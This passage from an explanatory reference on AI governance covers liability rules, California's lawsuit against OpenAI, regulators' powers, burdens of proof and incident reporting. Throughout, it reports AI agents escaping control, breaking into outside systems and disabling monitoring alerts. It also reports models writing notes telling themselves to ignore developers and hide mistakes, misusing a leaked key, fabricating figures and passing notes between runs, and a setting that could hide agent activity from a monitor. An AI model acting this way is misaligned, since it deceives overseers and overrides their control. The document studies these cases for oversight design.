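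A developer may be tempted to avoid learning about a danger if that knowledge would make fault easier to prove. Suppose a developer would owe $1 billion in damages for an accident if a court found it at fault. The court finds fault 20% of the time if the developer ran no tests, and 90% of the time if tests revealed the danger and the developer carried on. The developer would then owe an average of $200 million per accident if it ran no tests, and $900 million if it carried on despite the test results.

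A developer willing to repair its model could still gain from testing, because the results could help it prevent an accident. The incentive not to test is therefore strongest for developers that expect to carry on whatever they find, and these developers most need outside scrutiny.

Publishing a finding carries a similar risk. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state's lawsuit draws partly on OpenAI's own October report that agents had disabled monitoring alerts, and on its research the following month on why more capable models are harder to supervise. Another developer's lawyers could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

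Courts can treat a failure to test as negligence in itself. But they would have to decide after an accident which tests a reasonable developer would have run, and the field has few settled standards. A law can specify the required tests, records and reports in advance, so that a developer who skips them breaks the law even if nobody is hurt. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes combining such documentation duties with clearer liability. It acknowledges that this may raise costs and slow development, but predicts smaller effects than people usually claim.

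Strict liability more directly reduces the incentive to avoid testing. If a developer must pay $1 billion in compensation after an accident whether or not it tested, ignorance doesn't reduce what it owes. This is a good argument for strict liability even if developers usually mean well, because their lawyers would be less afraid of what the safety team might find. Punitive damages would still discourage testing if they depended on what the developer knew.

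Lawmakers could also protect candid reports. American law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for the people involved to cooperate with investigators. A similar rule for AI should leave the underlying records available to injured people. Otherwise, a developer could keep damaging evidence out of court by putting it in a report.

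### Charging for near misses

Compensation works badly when a company could cause far more harm than it could pay for. In a Noema essay, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company that made it and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Beyond that point, the company has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could be.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion could cause $10 trillion of harm. A precaution that lowers the chance of this by one in 10,000 is worth $1 billion to society, but only $50 million to the shareholders, who can lose no more than the company's value. They would have little reason to spend $200 million on it.

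Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore proposes punitive damages that "pull forward" the expected cost of a catastrophe. A developer would pay them after a smaller accident that it can survive, if the conduct behind that accident also risked something much worse. In simplified form:

punitive damages per accident = (chance of catastrophe × harm from catastrophe) ÷ chance of the lesser accident

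Suppose releasing a certain kind of model carries a one-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, so the expected harm is $1 billion per release. If 1% of such releases cause a lesser accident, damages of $100 billion per accident would make developers pay an average of $1 billion per release, equal to the expected harm. Economists call this "internalising" the risk, because it gives developers a financial reason to treat the risk as their own cost.

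A developer could try to reduce its expected damages by preventing only the lesser accidents. Suppose it spends $300 million on a filter that halves their probability from 1% to 0.5% but does nothing to prevent the catastrophe. If damages stayed at $100 billion per accident, its expected damages would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, saving it $200 million after the cost of the filter. The public would be just as exposed to the catastrophe, and half of the lesser accidents that could have warned of it would no longer happen.

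The published discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* covers this problem. Punitive damages would apply only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the lesser accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. A court could instead recalculate the charge. If lesser accidents become half as common, the formula gives $200 billion per accident, so the filter saves the developer nothing. But the court would have to know that the filter had not reduced the risk of catastrophe, which is the kind of technical question that developers themselves struggle to answer.

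The estimates would be very uncertain too. If the chance of catastrophe were one in 100,000, the charge in the example would fall from $100 billion to $10 billion. If it were one in 1,000, the charge would rise to $1 trillion. Opponents can say that no jury should choose among such figures. Supporters can reply that charging nothing also relies on an estimate, that the chance is zero, which is wrong if the danger is real.

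American law would have to change first. The same article identifies two main gaps in current law, which requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. A $100 billion award for a near miss that caused $50 million of damage would be 2,000 times the compensation. A legislature could try to create a separate charge for dangerous near misses, but developers would almost certainly challenge it.

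The plan also depends on near misses. Weil acknowledges that it can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. A scheming model that behaves well until it can take over may cause no small accidents for which a court could make the developer pay damages. Near-miss damages are therefore mainly a response measure for the open scenario.

### Insolvency, causation and delay

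Charging for smaller accidents helps with insolvency only if the developer can pay the larger bill. If the developer in the example had only $20 billion, a 1% chance of losing everything would cost it $200 million on average, one-fifth of the expected harm. In a February 2026 talk at Harvard College, Weil described a further measure that would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not find an insurer would have to stop or build a less dangerous model.

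An insurer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer and charge it less for better safeguards. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether insurance could regulate frontier developers in this way, but treats catastrophic risks separately. Insurers can learn from ordinary accidents, which happen often, but they have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and a single catastrophe could bankrupt both the insurer and the developer.

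*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes liability rules modeled on those for the nuclear industry. Developers would be strictly liable for certain catastrophic AI accidents, up to a cap, and victims could claim only from the developer, even if other companies had contributed. The cap and the single defendant would make the risk easier to insure. But the cap would leave the public bearing part of the largest losses, the problem that Weil's damages address. The paper argues that spending on safety against rare, extreme losses probably changes little with the amount at stake. If so, Weil's larger charge would improve safety less than the formula suggests.

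A claimant also has to prove causation. This should be fairly easy for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI has published a technical account of it. It would be much harder if one company trained a model, another modified it and a third gave it access to a bank. The gradual harms in the first part of *What failure looks like* would be even harder to trace, because many systems contribute to them and people disagree about whether anything is wrong. Making the developer the only defendant would settle whom to sue, but claimants would still have to show that AI caused the harm.

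Courts are also slow, and AI developers replace their models several times before a case reaches trial. Santa Clara County filed the lead paint case in 2000, and the manufacturers settled in 2019. The Tumbler Ridge shooting took place in February 2026, and the judge set a hearing for 17 December on OpenAI's request to move the cases to British Columbia.

Delay weakens deterrence but doesn't remove it. A company that discounts future costs by 10% a year treats $1 billion payable in five years as about $620 million today. But if its leaders think that AI will transform the economy within those five years, or that a rival is about to overtake them, they may give the future payment much less weight. Damages can't stop a training run that is already under way. To stop one, someone must ask a judge for an injunction, a court order to do something or to stop doing it.

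### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asked for such an order when he sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state doesn't yet have to choose between alleging that OpenAI saw the signs and failed to act, and alleging that it failed to see them.

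IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the two claims. California says OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading people about the safety of its testing and letting agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also says that unsafe testing is a public nuisance because its value to society is less than the damage it could do to companies, government bodies and internet users.

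OpenAI could argue that the attack on Hugging Face harmed one company and not the public at large. The state has tried to meet that objection by listing other incidents, including access to software repositories, public websites and foreign government databases holding health information. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported these cases itself, and they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

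California is seeking injunctions, the return of money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. The two named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, but $5 billion if it counted one misleading statement to each of a million people.

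An injunction could affect safety more than the penalties. For example, a judge could forbid OpenAI from running hazardous evaluations without specified isolation and monitoring. Such an order would work like a stop condition that OpenAI could not relax by editing its own policy, and OpenAI would risk punishment for contempt of court if it disobeyed.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He told the Associated Press that OpenAI takes misalignment seriously and that since the attack it has strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions.

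The reply about other labs has some merit as a complaint about fairness, since Anthropic and Meta have also reported intrusions by their AI systems, but it is weaker as a legal defence. In 1932, Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for lacking radios even though most of the industry had none, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The reply also barely addresses the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in May and June.

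IBTimes UK reported that no court had yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack, but OpenAI has published an account in which one of its own alerts led staff to the agents. Internal records and sworn testimony could resolve such differences.

Other plaintiffs want a court to stop more than unsafe testing. According to the National Law Review's *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*, Florida has asked for a temporary injunction that would bar OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. OpenAI could then no longer decide on its own whether to proceed while the case continued. But a judge would first have to decide who could approve the guardrails and by what standard.

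### Being told, inspecting and ordering a stop

A lawsuit usually begins after harm has occurred. A regulator can act earlier if it has the power to require reports of danger, inspect the model, and order a stop. Current rules grant these powers very unevenly.

| Body or rule | To be told | To inspect | To order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, under the EU AI Act | Can demand documents; developers of models with systemic risk must report serious incidents | Can test a model or appoint experts to do so | Can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market |
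| California's SB 53 | Developers publish safety frameworks and report some incidents | No power to test models | No power to halt development; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours | A new state office assesses developers | Fines, but no general power to halt development |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Can compel documents and testimony | Can require outside assessments as part of a settlement | Can ask a court to stop unfair or deceptive practices |
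| White House accord | Only what companies volunteer | Companies promise to use an outside auditor | None |

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask for access to a model, including its source code, and require a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk.

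These powers mainly cover models on the European market. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and an unreleased research model drove most of the attack on Hugging Face. Even a well-informed Commission might therefore have had little power to stop the evaluation in time.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mostly on disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

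The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has already broken its own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's May framework promises to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for cyber offence, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI did assess the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control.

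OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. If a court disagreed and found three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million, which is probably far less than a developer would lose by holding back a major model. The law also gives developers a reason to promise little, because they can be fined for breaking their promises.

SB 53's reporting duty also has gaps. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives it in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the incident may fit neither description. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised access to outside systems, regardless of the damage.

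New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and will create an office to oversee large developers, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. As introduced in 2025, another California proposal, SB 813, would have state-approved private organisations certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. This could bring in technical expertise that the state lacks. It could also weaken the incentive to keep looking for dangers after certification, and certifiers that compete for customers may be reluctant to fail them.

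An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can force companies to produce evidence, but to act against them it generally has to show that they acted unfairly or deceived consumers. A company that sells a model while openly admitting it is misaligned may not be deceiving consumers.

The White House accord is weaker. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an agreement on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee them. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) describes it as nonbinding. A company could still get into legal trouble for falsely telling the public that it follows the accord, since misleading safety claims are part of California's case against OpenAI, but a company that openly abandoned the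 accord would be harder to pursue.

States may also lose some of their power. In December 2025, Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a Federal Communications Commission inquiry that they feared would override state AI laws (California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025)). Overriding state laws before a national rule exists would leave less enforcement than there is now, though a single national rule could spare developers from complying with many different state laws.

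### Weighing regulators against self-regulation

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability should be the main way to govern AI because it directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers create risks for other people without bearing the full cost. He is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce proper regulation. With liability, nobody has to know the right precaution in advance, because the developer has a reason to find it. But in the worst cases there may be nobody left to sue, so someone also needs the power to intervene before the harm.

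One serious weakness of regulators is capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. California has a conflict of interest. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. California sued OpenAI anyway, so dependence on an industry doesn't always prevent enforcement. It might still make officials hesitate to order a stop that would cost the state far more than a lawsuit.

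Lack of expertise may be the harder problem. An official with the power to halt a training run still has to judge whether a strange result is a glitch or a danger, and most of the people who can tell the difference work for the developers. A regulator can hire outside evaluators, but they need access to the models. Britain's AISI has much of the expertise but cannot impose requirements. American attorneys general can sue, but they depend heavily on what companies disclose.

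Government procedure is also slow. California sued 126 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. In that time, OpenAI paused training, restarted it, released Astra, then paused and restarted training again. OpenAI had blocked the evaluation on the day it linked the attack to its agents, faster than any court could have acted. If regulators could order a stop only at the end of a full proceeding, they would act long after the decisions that mattered.

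A regulator could avoid much of this delay with a temporary order. The order would suspend the related work as soon as a specified event occurred, such as an agent breaking into an outside system, and the developer would get a hearing within days. To resume work, it would have to convince the regulator that the repair was adequate. As with a developer's own stop condition, the harder judgement about the model's aims could wait until the developer asked to restart.

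Self-regulation was faster in 2026, but outsiders mostly learned what the developers chose to publish. Fifteen states, including Pennsylvania, demanded more information from OpenAI after the attack (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California went further and served a subpoena, a legal order to provide evidence. The state says OpenAI responded with a "smattering" of public information, blog posts and redacted messages. California Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses the company of stonewalling (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

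Even with these limits, California's investigation produced a figure of more than 80 losses of control, higher than any number OpenAI had voluntarily made public or outside researchers had found. A regulator with the right to examine the records behind that figure could check how many cases were serious, when staff first noticed them, and whether the same faults returned after each repair.

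## Who decides inside a developer, and who must prove what

A developer's own staff decide what an incident means and whether work should continue months before courts and regulators see it. Their decision depends partly on who has to prove their case, who can stop the work, and whether anyone outside the project hears about the problem.

### The same evidence, two decisions

On 18 July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model from the Astra family added strange instructions to the summaries it writes for itself during long tasks. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that one told the next instance of the model to ignore the developer's messages. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* quotes another, "You do not answer to corporations or governments." OpenAI discovered the problem on 9 August and found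 27 affected summaries. It called the behaviour extremely rare and saw no obvious reward that explained it.

Suppose another developer finds the same thing in a model it plans to launch in ten days. The instructions have done no harm. They could be scraps of text the model absorbed in training, or a sign that it tends to escape supervision. The safety team and the launch team agree on all the evidence, and both put the chance of a dangerous tendency at 20%.

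At one company, safety staff must show that the model is more likely than not to be dangerous before anyone delays its launch. Their only evidence is 27 strange summaries, which harmed no one and have no known cause. They estimate a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, so it launches on time.

At another company, the launch team must prove the model is safe by showing that the chance of a dangerous tendency is below 5%. This team can't explain the summaries either, so the company delays the launch.

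The better standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If waiting would prevent the harm, the company can treat the delay as a precaution and weigh it using Learned Hand's formula for negligence. If a delay costs $50 million and the harm would cost $1 billion, the company should launch only if the chance of harm is below 5%. A 50% standard would be right only if the harm cost twice as much as the delay. The case for making the launch team prove safety gets stronger as the potential cost of a failure rises relative to the cost of a delay.

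The burden of proof also determines who has to investigate. Suppose a harmless model always passes a certain test and a dangerous one passes it half the time. One pass would lower the 20% estimate to about 11%, a second to 6% and a third to 3%, provided a dangerous model's results on the three tests are independent. After three passes, both companies would launch. They disagree only while nobody has run the tests. At the first company, the launch team gains nothing by running them, and the safety team has ten days to find evidence of danger. At the second, the launch team wants the tests finished as soon as possible and usually has the staff and computing power to run them.

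The United States made a similar change in drug regulation. Under a 1938 law, a company could start selling a new drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) raised no objection within a set period. Amendments passed in 1962 required FDA approval before sale and made companies prove that their drugs worked. The FDA then reviewed the drugs it had let onto the market under the old rules, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products (31%) ineffective. The review covered effectiveness, not safety, and critics have long argued that the new rules delayed useful drugs. Still, it shows that many ineffective products can reach the market when companies don't have to prove that they work.

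### What a launch team would have to show

Nobody can prove that a model carries no risk, so requiring such proof would block every launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes instead that the developer write a safety case arguing that using the model internally adds no meaningful risk beyond that of AI systems already available to the public. The case covers means (whether the model could do harm and conceal it), motive (whether it is inclined to) and opportunity (whether its access and supervision would let it).

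The 27 summaries mainly weaken the argument about motive. The launch team could still argue that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, or that monitoring would catch it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about lack of means to weaken as models improve, and they want developers to keep attacking their own safeguards to test arguments about opportunity. They think evidence about motive will matter most in the long run. A developer that launches a model despite unexplained evidence about its motives is therefore relying on arguments that will matter less for later models.

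If each model is compared with public models and may be slightly riskier than the last one released, a series of acceptable steps could add up to a large risk. Delaney and colleagues partly address this by requiring a report every three months even when no single change seems important, but a developer would also need a risk limit that does not rise with each release.

They would have developers make a safety case before using a model internally, because companies use their best models themselves for weeks or months before selling them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. If an incident invalidates much of the safety case, the developer would have 14 days to report a new one. The developer would still have to decide whether to keep the model running in the meantime, because the deadline does not require a pause.

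A launch team also has an obvious reason to choose easy tests. Delaney and colleagues therefore want each report to include the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and to explain any missing evidence. If another company's model has misbehaved badly, the report should explain why the developer's own model will not do the same.

OpenAI has shifted some of the burden of proof to the people who want to continue. After the attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that "we now require stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout all of training" (quoted on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi). "Stronger" could mean slightly or much stronger, so a written threshold matters here too.

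### Authority to stop, at a distance from the launch

An employee who notices a problem may have no right to interrupt the work. Stop-work authority lets anyone on the project pause the work without a manager's permission, and somebody else decides when it restarts.

The best test of a similar measure comes from medicine. The MERIT study, published in 2005, randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to carry on as usual or to let any staff member summon an emergency team when a patient met fixed warning criteria. Staff with the new authority called for help 8.7 times per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the other hospitals. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was not significantly lower (5.3 per 1,000 admissions against 5.9). Among patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care, staff had called the team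 for only 30%.

Permission to stop does little if people hesitate to use it. An engineer who halts a training run may cost the company millions of dollars and turn out to be wrong. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts helps by making a pause the default. Developers could extend the rule to problems that people notice without an alert, and promise not to penalize anyone for a mistaken stop.

A manager whose bonus or reputation depends on the launch date may also read an ambiguous sign as harmless. Separating safety decisions from launch targets means giving those decisions to someone who isn't responsible for meeting the date. A 2008 study by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons.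 The study was observational, and because withdrawals are rare, the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA scientists also disputed the underlying data. The study is suggestive evidence that deadlines can affect even officials who earn nothing from drug sales.

Clinical trials use a stronger form of separation. An independent board, not the researchers running the trial, sees the interim results and compares them with limits set in advance. In 2002 such a board recommended ending a trial of hormone therapy in 16,608 American women after an average of 5.2 years, instead of the planned 8.5, because breast cancer cases had crossed the limit. This is one example of a board stopping a large and expensive project under the project's own rules, and it doesn't establish how often such boards decide correctly. A developer could similarly give a group outside the launch team the results of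 alignment tests during training and the authority to end the run.

### Recording small incidents

People who see a warning sign many times without an accident tend to start treating it as normal, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". A low threshold for recording incidents works against this, because a pattern can show up in the records even when each case looks trivial to the person who saw it. Delaney and colleagues want the threshold for listing odd behaviour in a risk report to be "deliberately low", so that the list includes warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment.

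OpenAI's handling of the German wiki, where its agents had been exchanging messages, shows how a high threshold can leave known behaviour undisclosed. According to The Business Times, company officials knew about the activity and chose not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported. But that resemblance was a reason to record the activity, because a second case is evidence that the first was not a fluke.

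On 16 September 2026, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents. Besides the 27 summaries, they covered:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, which during training wrote summaries telling itself to hide mistakes from users.
- A model that found an exposed access key on the internet, used it without permission, and then invented the revenue figures it had failed to obtain.
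- Models that uploaded files to public websites, in one case to have something to cite for an answer they already had.
- Models in training that used an internal software store to pass notes between separate runs.
- Agents that were supposed to share a spreadsheet locally but put it on a public file host.

A developer that counts thousands of clean runs as evidence that a repair worked assumes that the runs are independent. If agents can read notes left by agents in other runs, many of those runs may amount to a single test.

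Under the framework, any employee can flag an incident, and safety and alignment teams investigate. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed deadline, so the public could wait longest to learn about the most important incidents. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face would have been a complex case.

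Even so, this is an improvement on what OpenAI did before. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the company had often waited until it could collect several cases or add them to a new model's documentation, and that it described its earlier disclosures as "ad hoc". OpenAI discovered the misuse of the access key on 25 May and disclosed it 114 days later. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that the company will now publish before it has fully corrected the behaviour.

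OpenAI still controls the important choices. Employees can ask for an incident to be made public, but technical staff decide whether to disclose it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether to investigate further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". OpenAI says it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

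A system that relies on employees to report problems will also miss many of them. In 2011, David Classen and colleagues compared ways of finding harm to patients in 795 records from three American hospitals. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had caught 4 cases, while trained reviewers who searched the records for warning signs found 354. A developer can search its agents' logs in the same way. OpenAI's monitoring produced a rate for one of its six cases, detecting instructions to hide errors or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra.

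Such a search works only if the records exist. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request.

Outsiders should be careful about comparing companies by the number of incidents they report. METR's list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, includes 21 cases from Anthropic's publications and 3 from an OpenAI post. This could be because Anthropic's models misbehaved more or because Anthropic published more. If readers punish the company that reports the most incidents, every company will have a reason to report fewer.

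### Protecting people who report

Some incidents are never recorded because employees fear the consequences of reporting them or because a manager suppresses their report. Protected reporting gives those employees a safe way to report to someone else.

In 2001 Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers who filed them from punishment. Naviair, the country's air traffic control company, received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. This is a before-and-after comparison in one organisation, with no control group, and it measures reports, not accidents. But flying could hardly have become 65 times as dangerous in a year, so most of the increase must have come from incidents that controllers would previously have left unreported.

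In the United States, pilots and controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which removes their names. NASA cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. The AI industry has little comparable. METR's list includes two incidents that companies shared anonymously, but individual engineers have no equivalent body to report to.

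California's SB 53 bars AI developers from retaliating against a covered employee who tells the authorities about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. A programmer who finds a dangerous result while doing other work may not qualify, and neither may an outside evaluator, so protection should depend on what a person saw rather than on their job title.

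### Evaluators inside the building

An embedded evaluator can learn about a problem without waiting for the company to publish it or for an employee to risk their career by reporting it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could work and two early trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own agents. That summer, METR and Redwood Research reviewed the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI and concluded that the agents had largely been trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

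| | Proposed design | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, summer 2026 | Anthropic, from October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | A continuous presence | One person for three weeks | Six days on site | Six people, with ongoing access promised |
| Access | The same as internal risk staff, with reasons for any refusal | Part of the agent-monitoring system | Transcripts, but no ability to query the model | Roughly the same as internal risk staff, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
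| What the developer can remove | Narrowly defined sensitive information | Some context, without marking every cut | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the review | Narrowly defined information, and METR can object in public |

The trial at Anthropic shows that this access helps evaluators find flaws. METR found that changing one setting could disguise an agent's activity so that the monitoring system would probably ignore it. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems. METR also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours. The trial involved one evaluator and covered a small part of one company, so the number of such flaws elsewhere is unknown.

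Under the proposed design, evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every three months and control its wording. They would disclose conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) likewise says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company. But CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports a concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, which these rules do not prevent. Even an evaluator with no shares has a reason to soften a harsh report if it expects to be replaced for publishing one. A regulator or an industry body could choose the evaluators instead.

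Publication rights are still in dispute. According to CNA, both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic now has three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's permission to publish, while METR, at the highest level, does not.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks after Anthropic's announcement, suggests how much redactions can still remove. METR states that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Either the terms for this assessment allowed wider redactions than Anthropic had announced, or "narrowly defined" covers a great deal. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers what kinds of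 evidence were missing. The subject made a dispute over redactions likely, because evidence of how much AI speeds up a company's research is also useful to its rivals. A report on an agent that ignored its instructions should need fewer redactions and would be a better test of Anthropic's promise.

None of these evaluators can stop a developer's work, whereas work in American slaughterhouses cannot legally proceed without a federal inspector present. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the weaker power to take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board, and eventually to a government body. They also want evaluators to keep their whistleblowing rights and be protected from retaliation by both their own employer and the developer.

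### When the board hears

Board review is meant for cases where managers know about a danger and decide among themselves to accept it. OpenAI's board has a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could play a similar role. The evidence that boards improve safety is modest. In a survey of the chairs of about 1,000 American hospital boards, published in 2010, Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein found that boards of high-performing hospitals paid more attention to the quality of care. Because the survey covered only one point in time, it cannot show that the attention caused the performance.

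No chair of a low-performing hospital in the survey thought its care was worse than typical, and 58% thought it was better. Boards that depend on management for information may share management's optimism. An AI developer's board would therefore do better to get reports directly from embedded evaluators, unedited by executives. In the case of the 27 summaries, the board should see the launch team's safety case, the strongest objection to it, and the name of the person who approved the launch.

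### Can a company be ordered to care?

Critics can object that all of this is procedure, and that what matters is whether people in the company want to hear bad news. California makes claims about OpenAI's culture in its lawsuit, but no court can order employees to be candid. A company under pressure might comply by holding the meetings and filling in the forms, then launch anyway.

Surgery offers good evidence for the objection. In 2009, a study of eight hospitals in eight countries found that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after surgical teams adopted a safety checklist, which includes pauses for anyone to raise a concern. When Ontario made its hospitals report publicly on their checklist use, they reported almost complete compliance. But a 2014 study of more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals found no significant change in deaths, which went from 0.71% to 0.65%.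 The first study had no control group and may have exaggerated the benefit. It is also plausible that some Ontario teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked.

Supporters can reply that the measures worth having leave evidence an outsider can check, unlike a compliance figure that a hospital reports about itself. An embedded evaluator can check the log of a training run to see who had the authority to pause it, when they learned of an alert, and what they did. An auditor can read the launch manager's contract to find out whether a bonus depends on the launch date. Evaluators can also stage an unannounced drill in which a harmless test agent breaks a rule, and time how long staff take to stop it. If nobody has stopped a run in a year, a drill helps show whether staff had no reason to stop one or were afraid to.

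These checks cannot catch everything. Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may censor themselves in front of evaluators or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see. Private interviews with staff would help, and METR has asked developers to allow them. A company could still hide its doubts, but it would have to keep them out of the safety case, the incident log and the board papers, and any employee who noticed the omission would have a place to report it.

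## Dividing research and policy effort between the two scenarios

Audits, laws, stop conditions and embedded evaluators compete for the same money, staff and political attention. How much should go to detection and how much to response depends partly on which scenario is likelier. A simple model, made for this reference and not taken from the literature, shows how. It has three quantities:

- m is the chance that an AI system becomes dangerously misaligned.
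- d is the chance that people see the misalignment in time, if it exists.
- r is the chance that seeing it leads to an effective stop or a real repair.

People avert a disaster only if they see the misalignment and then respond effectively, which happens with probability d × r. The risk that remains is:

risk = m(1 − dr)

If m is 20% and d and r are both 50%, people catch and stop a quarter of the dangerous cases, and the risk is 15%.

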